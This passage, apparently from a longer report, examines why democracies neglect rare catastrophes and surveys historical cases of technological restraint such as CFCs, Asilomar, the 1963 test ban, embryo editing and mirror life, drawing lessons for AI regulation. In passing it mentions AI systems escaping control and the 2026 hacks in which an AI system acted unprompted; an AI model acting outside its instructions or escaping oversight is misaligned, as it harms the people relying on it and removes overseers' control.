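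Short terms of office are only one reason people give for thinking that democracies handle long-term problems badly. MacKenzie (2013) lists three others in *Future Publics*: voters' immediate concerns, powerful groups with short-term interests, and the powerlessness of people who do not exist yet. Leigh points out that future people can't vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue. According to most theories of politics, politicians think about the next election, but Sheffer, Loewen and Lucas note in *Long-term policymaking and politicians' beliefs about voters* that direct evidence of this is surprisingly scarce. Researchers know more about how voters respond to what politicians do.

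### What voters reward

Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined about 3,100 American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They divided federal disaster spending into relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and earthquake planning. They then checked whether the president's party did better in a county when the government had spent more there than usual, allowing for national swings and disaster damage.

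Healy and Malhotra found that federal spending on disaster relief won votes for the president's party, while spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on votes. When relief rose from $1 to $10 a person, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points in the county, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Yet they estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage over one election cycle and about $15 in the long run. The margin of error on the $7 estimate runs from about $1.60 to $13, but even the low end is more than the dollar spent. The next project might save less than past ones if the government started with the most urgent. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

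The word "myopic" in the article's title doesn't fit its results very well. Spending in the last year before an election had much the same effect as spending over the last three years, which suggests that short memories don't explain how people voted. Even preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidential term won no votes. Votes depended instead on who received the money. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals but not relief spent on shared needs, such as clearing debris. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to prevent a worldwide catastrophe, because a government can't pay out that protection to individual voters.

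Voters may want prevention even if they don't reward it. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021. Of these, 69 percent wanted the government to put prevention before relief, and 20 percent wanted the opposite. The survey also asked how likely people would be to vote for hypothetical governors, some of whom had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for disaster spending. Spending more on prevention helped a governor about three times as much as spending more on relief. A smaller survey in 2023, when Covid-19 was less on people's minds, again found that most people put prevention first.

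Voters have also supported disaster preparedness in actual referendums. Gilens and colleagues found 11 preparedness proposals that state legislatures had put to voters since 1990. Voters approved 9 of them, a slightly higher rate than for legislature-referred measures in general. But supporters sometimes held the vote soon after a disaster, when it was easiest to win.

Gilens and colleagues suspect that presidents win no votes for prevention because voters rarely hear about it. Television crews cover floods but not new drainage systems. This lack of information would reconcile the two studies, because a survey that describes a governor's spending, or a ballot paper that describes a project, tells people what they don't know when they choose a president. Officials may also misjudge the public. Gilens and colleagues cite research in which state legislators wrongly believed that their constituents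 cared more about relief than prevention.

In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Short tells officials that spending on disaster prevention is unlikely to cause a backlash if it isn't wasteful, both parties support it, and officials explain why people need it.

### Why sensible voters may distrust prevention

Voters can't easily tell whether spending on prevention is wasteful. In *Preventing Prevention*, Gailmard and Patty (2019) built a model in which voters don't know politicians' motives. The voters in the model are fully rational and certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect them at very high rates and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

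Suppose that 80 percent of politicians are honest and the rest are corrupt and want to give contracts to their friends. An honest mayor builds an expensive flood barrier only if the town needs one, which is true 20 percent of the time. A corrupt mayor builds one 90 percent of the time. Voters who see a barrier going up, and can't judge the need for it, should lower their estimate of the chance that the mayor is honest from 80 to 47 percent. They would do better with a newcomer, who has an 80 percent chance of being honest. An honest mayor who wants to stay in office may therefore leave the barrier unbuilt even when the town needs it, which makes building one look even more suspicious.

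The people whom Gilens and colleagues surveyed didn't seem very worried about corruption and waste, which they thought only a fair-to-good reason to prefer relief. But an experiment in Jacobs and Matthews (2012), *Why do citizens discount the future?*, suggests that trust does matter. People valued a policy less if its benefits came later, largely because they were unsure that it would work and that later politicians would stick to it. There was little sign that they were simply impatient. If doubt is the reason, a government could win support for long-term policies by making them hard for its successors to undo.

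Successful prevention can also look like waste afterwards, because people may conclude from the small amount of harm that the danger was never serious. This is called the preparedness paradox. Many people later dismissed the work on the millennium bug as an overreaction because so little went wrong in January 2000. In the country with a 1 percent annual risk, 96 out of 100 four-year terms would pass without a disaster even if nobody had paid for protection. A term without a disaster is therefore almost no evidence of whether the protection was worth buying.

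False alarms make this neglect worse. In 2009, France's health minister, Roselyne Bachelot, ordered 94 million doses of vaccine against swine flu. The pandemic turned out to be mild, most French people didn't get the vaccine, and critics mocked her for wasting public money. Later governments let the country's huge stock of surgical masks shrink by more than four-fifths, and France ran short when Covid-19 arrived. Leigh notes that many other rich countries also lacked protective equipment and testing capacity in early 2020, despite earlier outbreaks of SARS, swine flu, MERS, Ebola and Zika.

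If a ban kept everyone from building superintelligence for twenty years, people would know what medicines and profits they had gone without, but they would not see the disaster the ban had prevented. Any successful ban on a catastrophic technology would have this problem for as long as it lasted.

### Leaving something for later groups

*Cooperating with the future* (Hauser, Rand and colleagues, 2014) tested whether people will make sacrifices for others who can never repay them. Groups of five played one after another, like generations. The first group had a pool of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 20. If the group took no more than 50 in total, the pool refilled for the next group; otherwise, all later groups got nothing. After each group's turn, there was an 80 percent chance that another group would follow.

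When players chose for themselves, 68 percent took no more than their fair share of 10 units, but the pools still collapsed. In the 18 games where a second group followed, only 4 of those groups found a full pool, and no fourth group did. Hauser and colleagues then had other groups vote on how much to take and gave every member the median vote. All 20 pools under this rule lasted until the game ended.

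Probability explains much of the difference. If 68 percent of people take their fair share and the rest take more, a random group of five has about a 15 percent chance of containing no one who takes more than their share, but an 81 percent chance of containing at least three fair players, enough to win a vote. Voting also reassured people who would hold back only if others did, and the proportion of fair players rose to 88 percent.

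The vote worked much less well when it bound only three of the five players and left the other two free to take as much as they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, 1.5 percent of pools survived 15 generations under this partial vote, compared with 84 percent when the vote bound all five.

So most people may care enough about the future to protect it, but they can't do it without restraining the minority who don't. A country that votes to restrict a dangerous technology is in the same position as the three bound players, because its vote doesn't bind its rivals. The experiment also left out much of what makes real decisions hard. The players knew exactly how much they could safely take, and no company lobbied them. If most players had been selfish, they would have voted to empty the pools.

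A personal stake in the future also helps. *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation* (Chang, Kristensen and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar game in which some players had a 50 percent chance of inheriting the resource themselves. These players cooperated more, except when they heard a recording of people chatting, which may have made them feel part of a larger crowd.

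### When democracies plan ahead

Elected governments do sometimes impose costs now for benefits that arrive decades later. Jacobs (2011), in *Governing for the long term*, investigated when they do so, using the history of pensions in Britain, Canada, Germany and the United States. Boston (2014), in *Governing for the Future*, summarises the three conditions that make it most likely:

- The government is fairly safe from defeat at the next election.
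- Political leaders mostly agree that the policy will bring long-term benefits and is unlikely to fail, for instance because later politicians can't easily misuse it.
- The organised groups that would have to pay find the policy acceptable, given their alternatives.

Canada's 1997 pension reform, for example, raised contributions early to avoid a larger increase later. Actuaries had warned that contributions would have to rise from less than 6 percent of earnings to about 14 percent by 2030. The federal government and most provinces agreed to raise them to 9.9 percent within a few years and have an independent board invest the surplus, which made it harder for politicians to divert the money. The governing party faced a divided opposition, so it could risk annoying some voters. Employers and workers disliked paying 9.9 percent, but they could see that waiting would cost them more.

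Strict AI regulation in the United States meets none of these conditions at the end of 2026. Control of Congress is about to change hands, the president and the heads of the leading AI companies disagree about whether the danger is real, and companies that dislike a rule can lobby against it. Pensions are also easier to plan for, because anyone can count today's 40-year-olds and work out when they will retire. Nobody can make a similar calculation of when an AI system will escape control.

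An autocrat doesn't face elections, but how far ahead he plans may still depend on how secure his hold on power is. Mancur Olson argued in 1993 that a secure dictator has some reason to invest in the country's future, because he expects to go on taxing it. A dictator who fears a coup may have a shorter horizon than any president, and has reason to take what he can before he loses power.

The evidence mostly favours democracies. The economist Matthew Kahn found in 2005 that they suffered fewer deaths from natural disasters than less democratic countries, even after allowing for income. Amartya Sen, also an economist, observed that no functioning democracy had ever had a famine. China lost tens of millions of people to famine between 1959 and 1961, partly because local officials were afraid to report bad harvests. Hauser and colleagues compared 128 countries and found that the more democratic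 ones had more sustainable energy policies, after allowing for income, corruption and several other differences. Such comparisons can't rule out every other explanation, but they give little support to the idea that abolishing elections makes governments plan further ahead.

Sen attributed the absence of famines in democracies largely to a free press and to governments' fear of losing elections. These pressures work well against famines and floods, which journalists can photograph and voters remember, but less well against a disaster that has never happened.

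### Dangers outside experience

*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) contrasts rare disasters with the overuse of shared resources, where people can learn from experience. For example, fishers who have emptied one bay may agree on limits for the next. Wiener gives three main causes for the neglect of catastrophes that allow no second try.

One reason people neglect rare disasters is unavailability. They judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples, and nobody can remember human extinction. Recent experience strongly affects whether people buy flood insurance, for example. The economist Justin Gallagher found in 2014 that after a flood in the United States, the number of people with flood policies in the affected area jumps by about 9 percent and then returns to normal within a decade, though one flood hardly changes the risk of another.

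Wiener's second cause is mass numbing, which means that concern doesn't grow in proportion to the number of victims. In a 1997 study, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people about aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp. People thought the aid was more worthwhile if the camp held 11,000 refugees than if it held 250,000. A catastrophe that would kill billions may therefore cause little more alarm than one that would kill thousands.

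The third is weak deterrence. Courts discourage carelessness by making people pay for the harm they cause, but a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent risk of an accident that would do $10 trillion of damage. A $2 billion precaution would halve the risk, saving the public an expected $50 billion. But the company can lose at most $100 billion, so the precaution would save it an expected $500 million, and it has no financial reason to take it. If the accident killed everyone, no lawsuit could follow. The owners would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but only as much as they value their own lives.

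Wiener concludes that the inability to learn from experience, rather than uncertainty, is the best reason to act in advance. A regulator may be very uncertain about a new food additive but can withdraw it if the first customers fall ill. He also warns that a precaution against one catastrophe can cause another. In a 2005 book review, he pointed out that trying to deflect an asteroid might break it into pieces more likely to hit the Earth.

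One of the two books he was reviewing was *Catastrophe* (2004) by the American judge Richard Posner, who also thought that psychology and politics lead people to neglect unlikely disasters. Posner concentrated on asteroids, abrupt climate change, bioterrorism and the remote possibility that a particle accelerator might create a kind of matter that would crush the planet into a small lump. His remedy was to calculate the costs and benefits of preventing such disasters. To show that his case didn't depend on a high figure, he valued each life at only $50,000, when the American government used about $7 million. He counted the 6 billion people then alive and, arbitrarily, another 6 billion in the future, which put the cost of extinction at $600 trillion. It would then be worth spending up to $60 million a year to remove a one-in-10-million annual chance of extinction.

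Wiener's review argues that this approach is difficult in practice because the smaller the probabilities someone is willing to consider, the more catastrophes they can imagine, and no government can guard against them all. The review also cites research by Slovic and others showing that people sometimes exaggerate rare and dreaded risks. *Technologies that were restrained* covers cases where dread led to excessive regulation.

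People can neglect some rare dangers and exaggerate others, depending on how easy each one is to picture. Most people have seen photographs of a plane crash or a ruined nuclear reactor, but no one has seen a particle accelerator crush a planet. AI is harder to classify, because films have often shown machines taking over the world. Wiener thought Hollywood's versions of disasters made them seem silly, so a familiar picture may not make people take a danger seriously.

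### Are people unfit for these dangers?

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued more pessimistically in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that human moral feelings evolved in small groups with simple tools, when people could affect only those around them and only for a short time. As a result, people care mostly about those close to them and the near future, and feel much less responsible for harm they fail to prevent than for harm they cause. Modern technology lets them affect the whole world for centuries, and makes mass killing far easier than saving the same number of lives.

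Persson and Savulescu thought liberal democracy was badly suited to this situation. Politicians need the votes of people who don't want to consume less for the sake of strangers or future generations. Privacy and personal freedom also protect the rare person who wants to cause a catastrophe. If one person in ten million would release a deadly virus given the chance, the world contains about 800 such people. They did not want a dictatorship, and instead called for research into moral enhancement, meaning drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and fair, to supplement moral education.

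The philosopher John Harris replied that such drugs could take away people's freedom to choose wrongly, and that there is little virtue in choosing well without that freedom. He preferred to rely on reasoning and education. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell have argued that evolved moral psychology is more flexible than pessimists assume. People abolished slavery and began to protect animals without any change in their biology.

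A moral enhancement programme would also be hard to start. Voters who won't pay a carbon tax for their grandchildren's sake seem unlikely to take a drug that would make them want to pay it, and the officials running the programme would have the same flaws as everyone else.

The experiment by Hauser and colleagues gives a further reason for doubt, because players with ordinary human psychology ruined nearly every pool under one rule and saved every pool under another. Changing rules is also much quicker than changing human nature. Several countries have tried it by creating public bodies to represent future generations, which *Domestic institutions for long-term decisions* examines. But this reply doesn't remove Persson and Savulescu's worry about the 800 people, because a vote can't restrain someone who ignores it. Two players who weren't bound by the vote were enough to ruin the pool, and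 one person with an engineered virus could cause a catastrophe.

### Polls on superintelligence

Experts are often calmer than the public about risks that people have experienced. Wiener predicted that rare catastrophes would worry experts more than the public. Recent polls on AI don't fit this prediction well.

Roussel and colleagues cite a 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute in which 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a prohibition, but Roussel and colleagues say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll from September 2026 supported its finding. In that poll, 55 percent said it would be good to slow AI development. A Pew Research Center study published in April 2025 found that 51 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, compared with 15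 percent of AI experts.

Experts also take the risk of catastrophe seriously, however. Roussel and colleagues report that forecasts of the chance of human extinction from AI often have a median of around 5 percent, which is very high for people to give about their own field. The Pew question was about AI in general, so some of the public's concern was probably about jobs or false information rather than catastrophe. AI experts have also chosen to work on AI, and many earn their living from it. A fairer comparison would put the same question about catastrophe to the public and to people who study such risks without building the technology.

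Polls may be a poor test of unavailability, because asking about a danger brings it to mind. Gilens and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking people what they thought about disaster spending before mentioning prevention, and 30 percent brought up prevention themselves. A similar question about AI would show how many people think of catastrophe unprompted. The hacks of 2026 also gave the public a real example of an AI system doing something nobody had told it to do. Wiener's theory would predict more public concern after such an event, so it may still describe the years before, when a few specialists worried about superintelligence and almost nobody else did.

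### Why public worry may not become policy

Large majorities often fail to get what they want. In April 2013, about 90 percent of Americans supported background checks on more gun buyers, but a bill to require them got only 54 of the 60 votes it needed in the Senate. In a 2014 article, Gilens and the political scientist Benjamin Page studied 1,779 proposed policy changes and found that even when about 80 percent of the public favoured a change, the government made it only about 43 percent of the time. After accounting for the wishes of affluent people and interest groups, they also found that average citizens had almost no independent influence. Critics reply that average and affluent Americans agree on most issues, which makes it hard to tell whose wishes influence policy.

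A politician's incentive to back a law depends as much on how strongly voters feel about it as on how many are on each side. Suppose 64 percent of voters favour an AI safety law and 36 percent oppose it, but only 3 percent of the supporters and 10 percent of the opponents would change their vote because of it. A politician who backs the law gains votes from about 1.9 percent of voters and loses votes from 3.6 percent. Lobbying adds to the pressure on the politician.

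By this measure, the midterms of November 2026 should have helped supporters of regulation, since over half of voters told exit pollsters that AI and data centres were an important factor in their choice. But a voter can choose only one candidate, who also has positions on taxes, abortion and immigration, so legislators can learn little from the result about which AI law the voter wants. The 64 percent who would delay superintelligence until it is safe may disagree about who should decide when it is safe and what they would give up for the delay, and the poll's question didn't mention any trade-offs. Gilens and colleagues told people that hypothetical governors had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for prevention, and polls on AI would be more useful to legislators if they included similar trade-offs.

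## Technologies that were restrained

Societies have given up several dangerous technologies that somebody wanted, which should hardly ever happen if fear of rivals, greed and short-term thinking usually win. Technological restraint is the decision not to develop or use a technology that is feasible and offers some advantage. Both sides in the argument over AI appeal to its history. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, wrote in *The Coming Wave* (2023) that for technologies with as many uses as AI, "proliferation is the default". In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) points to the limits people have set on nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans, and thinks governments can set similar ones for AI.

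The five cases below differ in who stood to gain from the technology, who feared whom, what people agreed to and whether they kept to it.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

Thomas Midgley, the engineer who put lead in petrol, also led the development of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in 1928. CFCs weren't flammable or poisonous, so companies used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, and later to clean electronics. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them down and releases chlorine that destroys ozone. Ozone shields living things from ultraviolet light. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated what would have happened if CFC production had kept growing by 3 percent a year. They found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065.

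The American company DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. In 1975, it promised in newspaper advertisements to stop if reputable evidence showed a danger to health, but it spent the next decade opposing regulation. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, where they were easy to replace, but replacing them in refrigerators was harder. DuPont cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules began to look unlikely.

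In September 1986, DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFCs. British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, and the company feared that Congress would restrict American producers but not their European rivals. It also knew that substitutes would cost several times as much as CFCs, so nobody would buy them unless governments restricted CFCs. DuPont was still years from selling a substitute for refrigerators, although the Europeans suspected it had substitutes ready. Supporting limits was therefore a risk, but a modest one, because CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue.

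DuPont's support had limits too. In early March 1988, its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not show a need for dramatic cuts. Less than two weeks later, a scientific panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and before the end of the month DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, agreeing to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999. They also agreed to stop importing CFCs and, later, products containing them from countries outside the treaty. A country that stayed out to make cheap refrigerators with CFCs would therefore have few places to sell them. Barrett has these trade measures in mind when he says that institutions can change a government's incentives. In 1990, the members created a fund to pay poorer countries' extra costs, and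 China and India soon joined the treaty. By 2009, every country in the United Nations had ratified it.

The United States had little reason to free ride. In 1988, its Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over more than a century. Even if no other country had cut its emissions, the benefits to Americans would have been about $1.4 trillion. The United States therefore resembled a state in the last column of the two-state race, which does best by holding back whatever the others do. The estimate is also some evidence against the claim that governments ignore the distant future, since it counted many people who had not yet been born.

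Replacing CFCs was often cheaper than companies had feared. Northern Telecom, a Canadian maker of telephone equipment, found ways to make circuit boards that didn't need cleaning with CFCs. It spent about $1 million on the change and saved about $4 million.

Countries have mostly complied with the Montreal Protocol. But smugglers brought CFCs into the United States in the 1990s, and in 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one type had been rising for several years. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. Scientists expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 state by about 2066.

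### Recombinant DNA and Asilomar

In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents. Another biologist phoned to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg put the experiment off. Two years later, other Californian researchers found an easy way to make recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the riskiest experiments of this kind, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics.

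The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, and replaced it with graded precautions. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and, in many cases, bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A few experiments stayed off limits. The US government based its 1976 guidelines for publicly funded research on these precautions, and relaxed the guidelines over the next few years as the experiments did no harm.

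Scientists could advance their careers by being first, but could not yet make much money from it. Genentech, the first big genetic engineering company, opened in 1976. Scientists also regulated themselves partly because they feared that politicians might do it if they didn't. Congress could have written the rules, and the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, did halt some experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months in 1976.

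Nobody is known to have broken the pause. The guidelines that followed had a harder test in 1977, when laboratories in California and at Harvard were racing to clone the gene for insulin. The Californian team used a ring of bacterial DNA that the government had not yet approved, then destroyed the results and repeated the work with an approved one.

The scientists at Asilomar depended on the same journals and funders, much as the farmers of Törbel shared a pasture. The organisers left biological weapons off the agenda while the Soviet weapons programme was adopting the same techniques. Easterbrook, in *AI Is Becoming More Like People*, correctly lists recombinant DNA among the technologies whose predicted horrors never came, but nobody could have known that in 1974, and it was worth pausing for seven months to find out more.

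### The test ban of 1963

In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with two and a half times the expected force. Its fallout sickened people in the Marshall Islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died. By the early 1960s, researchers were finding radioactive strontium from bomb tests in American children's milk teeth.

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958 without a treaty. In September 1961, the Soviet Union started again, and the United States followed two weeks later. Both said they wanted a ban on all tests, but instruments could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. Khrushchev, who suspected that the inspectors would be spies, would accept no more than three.

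After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union avoided their disagreement over how to verify a ban on underground nuclear tests by leaving those tests out. The treaty they signed in Moscow on 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from outside its borders.

The three governments gave up very little. Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground testing to win over his generals and the Senate, and the United States carried out about two-thirds of its more than 1,000 tests after signing. France and China refused to join and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The treaty sharply reduced fallout, which had been contaminating children's teeth, but it did much less for arms control.

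It is still evidence against the strongest version of the argument. Two governments that deeply feared each other and targeted each other's cities made a binding agreement about the technology they were competing in and kept it for decades.

### Edited embryos

In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. The girls could pass these changes on to their children. Most scientists already thought such editing was wrong or premature, and UNESCO's bioethics committee had opposed any genetic changes that descendants would inherit (UN News, 2015). Chinese guidelines also forbade editing of this kind, but He expected to be celebrated for doing it first.

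A court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui, who had created the first gene-edited babies, to three years in prison. In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries called for a worldwide moratorium on heritable editing, and China later made it a crime to implant an edited embryo. A 2020 survey by Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that, of the 96 countries with a policy on heritable editing, 75 prohibited it and none expressly allowed it. No treaty backs up these rules. The three children from He's experiment are the only publicly known births from edited embryos.

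The medical gain from editing embryos is small for now, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can already have several embryos tested and implant a healthy one. Other researchers in the field also had a selfish reason to condemn He Jiankui, since a scandal about designer babies could turn the public against gene therapy for existing patients.

Restraint on heritable gene editing may weaken if the technique becomes safer or someone sees a market for making children taller or more intelligent. In 2025, the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study embryo editing, with Sam Altman among its backers. It said it would first have to show that the technique was safe. The bioethicists Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson were still asking for credible international oversight in October 2026, according to *Rochester bioethicist urges rules before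 heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a pair of hands, but life uses only one of them. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and DNA contains right-handed sugars. Mirror organisms would use the opposite forms throughout. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that a mirror bacterium could be very dangerous because immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise their targets largely by shape, so they might miss it. Most antibiotics would fail for the same reason. Doctors might eventually develop drugs for people, but nobody could treat every wild plant and animal.

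In December 2024, 38 scientists from nine countries published a warning in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They argued that nobody should create mirror organisms, even ones with built-in safeguards, unless compelling new evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary. They also asked funders not to support such work. Some of them had been trying to create mirror life before they changed their minds, according to *Danger in the mirror* in The Biologist.

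Researchers seem to have heeded the call not to create mirror organisms so far. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, reports that no research group is known to be working on them, though the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019. Several American funders have ruled out supporting such work. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, reports that by July 2026 an American and a Chinese arms control organisation had jointly stated that such organisms "should never be created", and the British government had promised to work on reducing the risk. The Carnegie Endowment has convened an international group to recommend policies, and its four co-chairs include the head of an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

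The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund organises much of this apparently broad movement. The people who wrote the warning use the fund to convene meetings. It also provides the secretariat for Carnegie's group and asked the National Academies in Washington to hold a workshop on the subject. This doesn't make the warning less sound, but the number of meetings and statements overstates how many institutions reached the same view independently.

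Where mirror-life research should stop is still undecided. Some mirror molecules could make useful drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the molecules by themselves are not the worry. But each step from molecules towards a cell makes the next one easier. Some scientists would stop short of building a mirror version of the ribosome, the machine that makes a cell's proteins. Gérard Escher argued for narrow red lines of this kind rather than sweeping global frameworks in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026). The European Commission's ethics advisers wrote in October 2026 that stopping points should be discussed now (Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research*).

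Nobody can make mirror life yet, so it is not strictly a case of restraint. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) puts it ten to thirty years away. *Biological risk from the mirror world* describes a minor, lightly funded field and estimates that mirror life is decades off unless AI speeds up biology. WHO sees few benefits beyond satisfying curiosity. The main practical use would be producing mirror drugs in mirror bacteria, but chemists can probably make enough of those drugs without the bacteria. The warning against creating mirror life will only really be tested once a small laboratory is able to create it.

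### How researchers collect such cases

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has tried to gather cases more systematically. It looks for "resisted technological temptations", in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but gave it up because of harms that would mainly have fallen on others. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* describes how researchers brainstorm, ask colleagues and search the literature for candidates, then pick a promising one and record how much value people gave up and why.

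By late 2023, they had investigated three cases, which AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* sets out:

| Technology | Estimated value given up | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling the planet by geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments it would need |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Accidents, local opposition that became national, and political decisions |
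| Infecting volunteers to test vaccines | For Covid-19, $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1,000,000 lives | Ethics boards get blamed for harm to volunteers but not for delay |

CFCs and the genetic engineering of humans are on a longer list of plausible cases that the group had not investigated.

The temptation was weaker than the large sums suggest, because much of the value would have gone to the public. A drug company that released a Covid-19 vaccine a month earlier could have saved thousands of lives without earning much more. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. The gain to any one actor might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion.

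In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and a 10-gigaton bomb that the physicist Edward Teller proposed. Maas has said that his preliminary list has about 160 candidates, many of which need much more study.

Maas sorts the cases by cause, and the causes vary widely. Weavers went without the flying shuttle for about five thousand years because nobody thought of it, which is not restraint in any useful sense. He attributes the decline of early electric cars in America partly to a belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but heavy batteries with a short range seem a more likely explanation. If a technology failed because it was expensive or didn't work well, we learn little from its failure about whether people can resist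 one that is affordable and works. Maas accepts that motives are hard to separate, but thinks that treaties, public opinion or real concern about risk decided at least a few of the cases.

Charlie Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism* uses six case studies to estimate how much protests contributed to restraint. Protests raised the chance of the early national bans on CFCs by an estimated 5 to 25 percentage points, and the chance of Europe's halt on new genetically modified crops in the late 1990s by an estimated 30 to 50. Harrison spent two to five hours on each case, so these figures can be little more than informed guesses. Harrison acknowledges this and discloses having taken part in AI protests.

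### Was restraint easy?

A sceptic can look at the five cases and conclude that people gave up only what they could easily spare:

| Case | What people gave up | Substitute | Feasible at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | A cheap and useful chemical | Other chemicals and processes | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | Seven months of some experiments | The same work with better precautions | Yes |
| Nuclear tests | Tests outside the ground | Underground tests | Yes |
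| Edited embryos | A treatment that few couples need | Choosing among embryos | Yes, but not safely |
| Mirror life | A scientific ambition | Chemical manufacture of mirror molecules | No |

The sceptic is largely right. None of these cases required a powerful state or company to give up the thing it most wanted. The same is true of Nixon's decision to renounce biological weapons, which he could make because the United States had nuclear ones. When a government was asked to give up what it most wanted, as under the Baruch Plan, it refused.

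But it is easy to underestimate a sacrifice after someone has made it. In the 1970s, the CFC industry warned that restrictions threatened about 200,000 jobs. Teller told the Senate in 1963 that the test ban would endanger the country, and 19 senators voted against it. Maas describes a general version of this mistake, in which people assume that a technology their ancestors abandoned was never worth much.

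The prospect of regulation can also affect whether companies develop substitutes. DuPont slowed its search for CFC substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely and sped it up when limits were coming. If governments had waited for a perfect replacement before limiting CFCs, they might have waited a very long time.

These cases share some other conditions. Few parties mattered: a handful of chemical companies, three nuclear powers, a few dozen laboratories. Outsiders could usually detect a serious breach, because CFCs and fallout are measurable in the air and He Jiankui wanted to publicize the birth of the gene-edited twins. In every case except perhaps the test ban, the companies or researchers involved also had their own reason to want limits, either a market for substitutes or the public's goodwill. Scientists who knew the technology best gave the warning.

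AI meets only some of these conditions. Few companies can build the most advanced models, and many of the people warning about them are experts. But the gain from AI is enormous, and it has no substitute. AI also earns money at every stage of its development, whereas Maas notes that technologies abandoned by a single country often needed long development with no profit along the way. Korzekwa adds that a half-built nuclear power station is much easier to recognise than a data centre training a dangerous model.

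### Nuclear power and the cost of dread

Societies sometimes make the opposite mistake and regulate a technology more strictly than its danger justifies. Nuclear power is the usual example. Per unit of electricity, coal has killed hundreds of times as many people, mainly through air pollution, even when deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima are included. Yet when Slovic and colleagues asked people in the 1970s to rank 30 risks, students and members of the League of Women Voters put nuclear power first, while experts put it twentieth.

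Korzekwa argues this dread has been very expensive. In his account, until about 1970 reactors became cheaper as companies built more of them, as most technologies do. Then safety rules and public opposition raised costs and slowed construction, which gave engineers fewer chances to learn how to build reactors cheaply and safely. He says safety oversight raised the cost of building an American plant tenfold. He also thinks regulators' incentives are lopsided, because they take the blame if they approve a reactor that goes wrong and get little credit for one that runs well.

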